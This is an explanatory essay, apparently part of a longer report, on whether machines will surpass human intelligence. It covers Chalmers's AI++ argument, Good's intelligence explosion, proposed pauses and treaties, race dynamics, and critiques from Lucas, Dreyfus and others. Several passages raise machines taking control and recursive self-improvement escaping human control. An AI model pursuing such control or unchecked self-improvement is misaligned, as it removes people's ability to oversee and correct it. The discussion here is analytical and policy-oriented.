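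A more literal plan, to rerun evolution on computers, looked less feasible. They put the number of neurons in all the animals alive at one time at about 10^25. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when they wrote, managed 10^16. Ordinary computers were then improving by a factor of ten about every 6.7 years, and at that rate even the lower figure was a century away. They expected shortcuts to reduce the computing needed by many factors of ten, but could find no good way to estimate how many.

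Engineers have taken a different route from evolution, and neural networks trained on human writing now do things that only people could do ten years ago. This is more direct evidence than any analogy with evolution. A sceptic can fairly object that language models, unlike evolution, had the products of human intelligence to copy. The objection doesn't weaken the argument where people have written down what they know, because the argument doesn't require engineers to start from nothing. It matters more for manual skills such as an electrician's, most of which nobody has written down. For those skills, the argument still relies heavily on the analogy with evolution.

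### Room above the human level

Human brains evolved under limits that engineers don't face. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre draws hundreds of millions of watts. Natural selection also favoured better abstract reasoning only as far as it helped our ancestors leave descendants. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest intelligence possible.

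Machines also have advantages that don't depend on thinking better. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times, although a neuron does much more each time. A model can also take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The most important advantage may be that models can be copied. Every new surgeon spends about a decade learning what older surgeons know, but once one model has learned a skill, engineers can run thousands of copies the same day. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 440 years of work in under four days, though an hour of an agent's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

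Turing foresaw some of this in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on a radio discussion programme in Manchester. He pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control.

These advantages help a machine that is already competent. If a model cannot wire a house, ten thousand copies of it cannot either, and they are likely to make the same mistakes. But a machine that only equalled a good professional could surpass the whole profession on speed and cost, which count towards HLMI.

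### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

Chalmers asks how far machines would go once they had caught up. He defines three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and he qualifies each of the four with the words "absent defeaters":

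1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means within the sum of the three periods. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, which are disasters and shortages of resources, and motivational ones, which are disinclination and active prevention. He keeps the definition narrow because the argument would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

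Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ requires engineers to reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in ever finer detail isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. He expected machine learning to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. They have done both many times since 2010. It was an open question whether models that learn from human writing would stall at the level of the writers, but in mathematics, at least, they haven't.

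A more basic complaint is that "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" assumes a single scale of intelligence. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected in a piece published by IEET that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's article does define them, but in terms of intelligence, so it only partly answers the complaint. A crow, a chess program and a diplomat are good at different things, and there may be no fact about which is the most intelligent.

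Chalmers replies by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He considers a capacity G, such as programming, where an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. He also considers any ability H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If we can build systems with more G than we have, G will grow from one generation to the next, and H will follow. If each generation has 1.1 times the G of the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The danger is that H may not rise with G, which Chalmers calls a "correlation obstacle". For example, programming ability might improve greatly while the ability to make peace hardly improves. The uneven record of 2026, with famous proofs but few useful household robots, suggests that he was right to worry.

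The objection does less damage to the claim that machines will surpass us than to the idea that improving a single ability improves all the others. HLMI is defined task by task, and different machines may do different tasks, so nobody has to rank a crow against a diplomat.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how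 to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the line often omit.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a related "speed explosion" in 1985. If computer speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but Chalmers doubts that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

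Whether an explosion happens depends on how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of computers. Let r be the number of times its research ability doubles whenever the total amount of research doubles. Because research speeds up as ability grows, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2 that factor is 0.71, so the doublings come faster and faster. With r = 1 they come at a steady pace, and with r = ½ each takes twice as long as the last. Good's explosion therefore requires r to stay above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 3.3 years at r = 2, ten years at r = 1 and 1,023 years at r = ½.

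Chalmers similarly assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would never be more than about 21% better than the designers who began the series. Chalmers expects the improvements to grow instead. He says that the relatively small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

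The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this evidence far too thin. It is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more.

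Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. AI research has parts that are hard to speed up, such as building chip factories and power supplies. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential growth in compute produced roughly linear gains in performance.

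Falling productivity does not rule out an explosion, because r can stay above 1 while productivity falls, as happened with chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. If AI's research ability grew in step with the number of transistors, Thorstad's own example would favour Good. His stronger point is that ability doesn't grow in step with such quantities, and the linear gains in chess and weather forecasting support this. Whether doubling the efficiency of AI systems comes close to doubling the useful research they do is an empirical question, and the dispute depends on the answer.

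Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the feedback has begun. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build their successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". Forecasters have tried to measure the resulting speed-up, but a measurement of the first doubling or two is weak evidence about the tenth. Thorstad gives a good example of the mistake of extrapolating too far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population. It matched the existing data well but reached infinity in 2026, whereas the world now has a little over eight billion people.

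Machines could surpass us without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that they may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that they will quickly exceed it by orders of magnitude. If r is below 1, people and machines together can still improve machines, but more slowly. Diminishing returns are therefore mainly a reason to lower h, the yearly chance of success. They raise q, the chance that machines never surpass us, only if progress stops before machines reach our level.

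### Whether people will go on building

Unlike the other premises, which are about how the world works, this one is about what people will choose to do. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to superintelligence, but forecasters mostly set them aside. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers they surveyed to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues similarly made their dates conditional on nobody imposing a substantial deliberate slowdown. The median dates from both sources are therefore conditional on nothing stopping progress, and anyone who takes a long halt seriously should expect a later date.

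Situational defeaters would probably only delay the machines, unless a catastrophe ended advanced industry. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, could delay them by years. Disinclination has also been temporary so far. Funders lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times the work resumed. The remaining possible defeater is active prevention.

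In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and set out a staged path towards it. The drafters accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would open some routes to authoritarian abuse, but they think racing to build superintelligence is worse.

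The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each verifies that the other is complying. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox explain that the deal bans runaway intelligence explosions and uses the decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should open up "everything but the model weights", the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Even with the delay, output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, which is fast by any past standard.

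One reader of the announcement objected that a government that believed superintelligence was coming and was that dangerous would take over the companies building it, while a government that didn't believe this would have no reason to make a deal with China. On this view, the plan needs leaders who are worried enough to sign a treaty but not worried enough to nationalise the companies. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not expect their audience to listen, but still think it is worth recommending what would be good.

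#### The companies' own proposals

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, though not to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Under his plan, outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to the companies, which Anthropic immediately promised to give. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards, with waivers from competition law if necessary. Governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states, possibly with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

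AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development. But Amodei's proposal assumes that people will keep building AI. He said that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply hand it to authoritarian powers.

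Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went a little further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman write that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond our understanding, and that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

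Their main yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify what the milestone is or who would verify it.

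Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could perhaps keep improving its models with such techniques without appearing to cross it. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them from its own internal code. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard.

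Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over who should decide. Hours before the OpenAI proposal, Anthropic's Amodei published a second essay calling for a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI relies on agreement among the laboratories. Diario TI points out that neither company proposes to halt development.

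In the earlier formula, nearly all of these proposals would lower h and leave q unchanged. Under Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, and Amodei wants a delay of a year or two. OpenAI's limits could in principle last forever, but Altman and Brockman expect them to rise. Only the statement and the draft treaty could prevent superintelligence permanently, and only if their conditions were never met.

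### Whether competition makes it inevitable

Many people in the industry doubt that anyone could stop AI development even if they wanted to. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, wrote in his newsletter that many colleagues feel trapped. They think that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Chalmers heard a similar argument about countries at West Point, the American military academy, where the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would build it first.

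The reasoning has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals each score 6 if both pause and 3 if both race, while a lone racer scores 10 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 3 apiece when they could have had 6. But suppose that racing by either or both of them brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with −10. A lone racer's expected score is now 0, which is worse than the 6 from pausing together. A rival who trusts the other to pause therefore does better by pausing too. A rival who expects the other to race still does better by racing, because the expected score is −3.5 for racing and −5 for pausing.

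With these invented scores, the tipping point is a 20% chance of disaster. Below that, the temptation to race alone remains. So competition makes building inevitable only if the rivals think the danger is modest or cannot check on each other. Both conditions could change, and the plans for verification and outside evaluators are meant to change the second. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses are short and both companies intend to carry on, but the pauses would not be expected under a strict version of the inevitability argument.

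People have also held back from technologies. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban cloning people, the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. If every feasible technology were inevitable, somebody would probably have cloned a person by now.

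Cloning is an easy case, though, because few people want a clone, armies have no use for one, and the attempt would probably produce many failed pregnancies for each living child. Two related technologies have been harder to restrain. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite a strong scientific consensus against it, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. AI resembles biological weapons more than cloning, since a country that cheats might gain a decisive advantage.

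It may be harder to cheat with AI, at least for now. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could find these data centres more easily than a laboratory that grows anthrax. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a limit that works today may be useless in twenty years unless governments keep tightening it.

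The best argument for inevitability is that restraint would have to hold every year, because machines that surpass us need to be built only once. If a ban has a 2% chance of breaking down in any year, it has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. Chalmers says, more cautiously, that it is not obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely. But the yearly risk could change. If it starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year, as it might if a ban hardened into a taboo, the chance that the ban never breaks down is about 67%. If the compute needed to build superintelligence keeps falling, the risk will tend to grow instead, and a ban will almost certainly fail eventually.

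## Arguments that machines cannot do it

Critics of the argument that machines will eventually surpass us mostly deny that people can build a machine that does whatever the brain does. Some argue that no machine will ever match what people can do. Others, and sometimes the same critics, argue that a machine would lack understanding, consciousness or some other inner quality, however well it performed. A sound argument for the first claim would push q, the chance in the earlier formula that machines never surpass us, close to 1, but the second claim has no effect on q because all four of the forecasters' thresholds measure results.

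Claims about what machines cannot do vary in strength. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them using the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how long it takes them. Some critics claim that no computer could ever reproduce a given human ability. Others claim that a computer could but would take impossibly long, that it could not learn the ability from a feasible amount of data, or that today's networks cannot represent it. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models are really about learning, including some that sound much broader. He puts the view that human language is not a computation at all in a separate category.

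### Lovelace's objection

Lovelace's remark about Babbage's planned computer becomes an argument against machine originality with one more premise:

1. A computer does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Nobody knows how to order something truly new, because anyone who knew how would already have it.
3. So a computer never produces anything truly new.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several replies to Lovelace. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machine she knew about, and had not shown that nobody could build one that learns. He also doubted that people would pass a test of originality, since a person's "original" work may have grown from what teachers planted or from well-known principles. And he reported that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people find this odd because they assume that anyone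 who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Chess is a counterexample, because millions of people know the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can.

People can order a computer to find something without knowing what it will find. Turing wanted to build a machine like a child's mind and then teach it, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside. Engineers now do roughly this when they train a network to reduce its errors, and the resulting abilities often surprise them.

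The Riemann proof is a direct counterexample to the objection, because its decisive steps were new even to the people whose writing Claude had learned from. A narrower objection remains, that people chose the problem. Riemann came up with the hypothesis and Claude helped to prove it, so someone could still argue that machines originate answers but not questions worth asking. That is a claim about performance, and mathematicians can test it by seeing whether machines pose conjectures that people want to work on.

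### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence G, a statement about whole numbers, that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, G would be false and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

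Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that nobody can explain the mind as a machine:

1. Any machine that does arithmetic works according to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove F's sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So, whatever the machine, the mathematician can do something that it cannot.
5. So the mathematician's mind is not a machine.

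The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas could have based his argument on a simpler theorem of Turing's about the limits of computers. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, later explained that he chose Gödel's theorem because it also raises questions of truth. It shows that the machine cannot prove a certain statement, G, and that G is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas were right, nobody could build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities, even in principle.

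Most critics attack the premise that the mathematician can see that G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam did so in 1960, a year before Lucas's article appeared. The mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. Concluding that G is true also requires knowing that F is consistent. Mathematicians can justifiably be confident of this for a small, familiar system, but Lucas needs the F that would match all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Nobody has written that system down, and if someone did, it would be far too large and messy for anyone to see at a glance that it is consistent. Logicians have misjudged much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on one he thought was sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it.

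Lucas anticipated this problem and answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people who contradict themselves treat the contradiction as a mistake and correct it. This is a fair description of people, but it would also describe a machine that checks its work and withdraws its errors. Being willing to correct mistakes also doesn't prove that one's reasoning is consistent.

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the same journal, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His best-known contribution is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a worse mind than the rest of us, and a machine has much the same kind of trouble with its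 own G.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to repair it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The repaired version runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that all my mathematical reasoning follows the formal system F, and that I know this.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. So I can conclude that F is sound, and that F stays sound when I add my knowledge that I am F. Call the enlarged system F′.
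4. So I can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But I reached that conclusion using only F′, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. So the supposition was false, and my reasoning does not follow F.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the fault lies in the premise that a reasoner knows its own reasoning is sound. He argued that this premise alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine, so the contradiction is no evidence against machines. Penrose's argument also required a physical process in the brain that no computer could imitate, and he proposed quantum effects in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these quantum states would last at most about 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to act, ten billion times longer. Penrose's collaborators dispute Tegmark's figure.

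The more modest conclusion that Gödel himself reached in 1951 survives: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no person could ever solve. He hoped for the first alternative but did not think he had proved it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that if a person is a machine, they may be unable to find out which one.

None of this gives people an advantage in ordinary mathematics. A machine restricted to one formal system could prove more theorems than any mathematician alive and still be unable to prove its own G. The 2026 proofs are consistent with this, since the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is provable in a formal system. Anyone who expected Gödel's theorem to keep machines out of research mathematics was wrong, but Lucas's argument did not require him to expect that. In 1961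 he allowed that people might one day build something with a mind of its own, though he would not have called it a machine.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in 1965, in a report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, most researchers were trying to build intelligence by writing down facts and rules. Dreyfus had studied Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people get by mostly on practical know-how. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) developed an argument that one can set out like this:

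1. Human intelligence depends on skills, and on a sense of what matters in a situation, that people acquire by having bodies and needs and living among others.
2. Nobody can fully state these skills as facts and rules.
3. A computer can use only what programmers state as facts and rules.
4. So a computer cannot have human intelligence.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people become experts. A learner driver follows the instructor's rule and changes gear at a set speed. An experienced driver listens to the engine and feels the hill, and could not list every case where the rule is wrong. The brothers also tested a chess master, Julio Kaplan, who played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he was not finding his moves by working through rules.

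Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. In 1984 the Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand, and after decades and millions of entries it had not produced a machine with common sense. A related difficulty is knowing which facts are relevant. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has stormed out of the room, and later uses the episode in a novel. Nobody could list in advance the facts that such a person will need.

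Learned systems disproved the premise that a computer can use only what programmers state. A neural network can recognise a face without anyone giving it rules for doing so. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, and by playing against itself it learned to judge positions well enough to beat the best conventional program. AlphaZero also searches ahead, but it judges positions more as Kaplan did than by following stated rules.

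The Dreyfus brothers accepted in 1988 that networks avoid the objection about rules, but raised another. A network must generalise from its examples to new cases, and there are endless ways to do so. They argued that to generalise as people do, it would need to share our sense of which cases are alike, and so perhaps our needs, our emotions and a body like ours. Language models are strong evidence against this, at least for anything people do in words. They have no bodies, yet they learn from text much of what people find relevant, presumably because people with bodies wrote it.

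Dreyfus's argument still has defenders when it comes to skills that nobody writes about. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe describe a practical intelligence that works below the level of consciousness and underlies the rest of our thinking. They hold that no training data for it could ever become available. That seems too strong, because a robot can produce its own data by practising. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and nobody had to describe the finger movements. The hand often dropped the cube, and robots today are still far behind an electrician. Dreyfus's argument is therefore a good reason to expect machines to take longer to learn physical skills, but it doesn't show that they never will.

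### Complex systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith have a more ambitious argument, which they first set out in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They claim that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, as University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* reports. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critique by a computer scientist at the same university, breaks the argument into steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

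1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that predicts how a complex system behaves.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which takes such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system, but they deny that people could ever find the equations needed to copy it. They define a complex system, such as an organism or the weather, as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a working engine, whose behaviour people can capture in equations.

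Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average across many gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, and √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95, so they lose about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 would have about £13,000 on average, but the typical one would have about 52 pence.

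Machine learning, they say, relies on the future resembling the past. Engineers train a network on examples from one distribution, the pattern of cases that some process produces, and low error on those examples predicts low error on later cases only if those come from the same distribution. Human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new kinds of cases, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance in the world.

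That is correct, but something can be possible without being guaranteed. A person who grows up in a village and moves to a city has no guarantee of coping either, but usually does. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to novel situations without preparation, and they agree that people have it. So the brain, a physical system, manages this without an exact model of the world. Evolution also produced the brain without any model of it, so the premise that engineers must have one looks false.

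Rapaport makes a related distinction between emulating the brain, which means going through the same steps, and simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. AI researchers mostly want the results. He also asks why the model has to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith want driverless cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Rapaport adds that a partial model may even be an advantage, because an agent that tried to consider everything could not act in time.

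Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded perfection. They say that nobody knows how to model intelligence at any level of exactness, even that of a parrot that solves a new problem while foraging. Rapaport's other objection is the better one, that being unable to model intelligence with existing mathematics doesn't show that no mathematics could ever do it. Showing that would take a proof, like Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, but few people before Newton and Leibniz would have expected calculus.

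Some physicists believe that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. In their 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to the brain would require specifying the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. They are right that nobody will build a mind this way, but nobody is trying to.

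In the article, published on 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith also predict that properly designed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Six weeks later Alpöge released the Riemann proof, which was in nobody's training material. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a logic system, with fixed rules and answers that a computer can check, so success there is little evidence of what machines can do in open-ended life. This answer is reasonable, but it defends a narrower claim than the one they made. It also fits poorly with their earlier work, which used conversation as the leading example of something machines could not manage. AI has since out-argued champion debaters in text chats about politics.

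Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they criticise benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. About 59% of those problems had serious flaws, and some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. When researchers built a harder version from code that was not public, leading models first scored about 23%, against more than 70% on the old one. Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes a model look worse. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis. Their case leaves only a doubt, which short tests cannot remove, about how machines will do over months or years in surroundings that keep changing.

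### Whether learning to be human-like takes too long

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could in principle behave as people do. But they argue that nobody could find such a program by learning from data, because the search would take too long.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. The engineer can draw as many samples as time allows from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. The samples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

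Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn at random, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. So |B_s|/|B| is the score random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition.

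This is a very low bar. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing scores 5%. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, a program scoring 5.1% would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues say that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. If the time doubled with each extra digit, a situation of 300 digits would take about 2 × 10^90 steps, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

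Their proof works by connecting the engineer's task to a problem that theorists already know to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives pairs (x, y), where x is a string of binary digits and y is a single digit, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable. The argument is then:

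1. If the engineer had a fast learning method, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. They would treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh pairs. If one of them beat chance, a perfect program must exist.
2. No fast method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. So the engineer has no fast learning method.
4. So any AI system that people make in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

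Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the step from the engineer's method to Perfect-vs-Chance. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can run quickly, including one that scrambles its output like a secret code. The method could be excellent on human behaviour and useless on scrambled output, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The article uses D for human behaviour in its informal part, but for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly in its proof.

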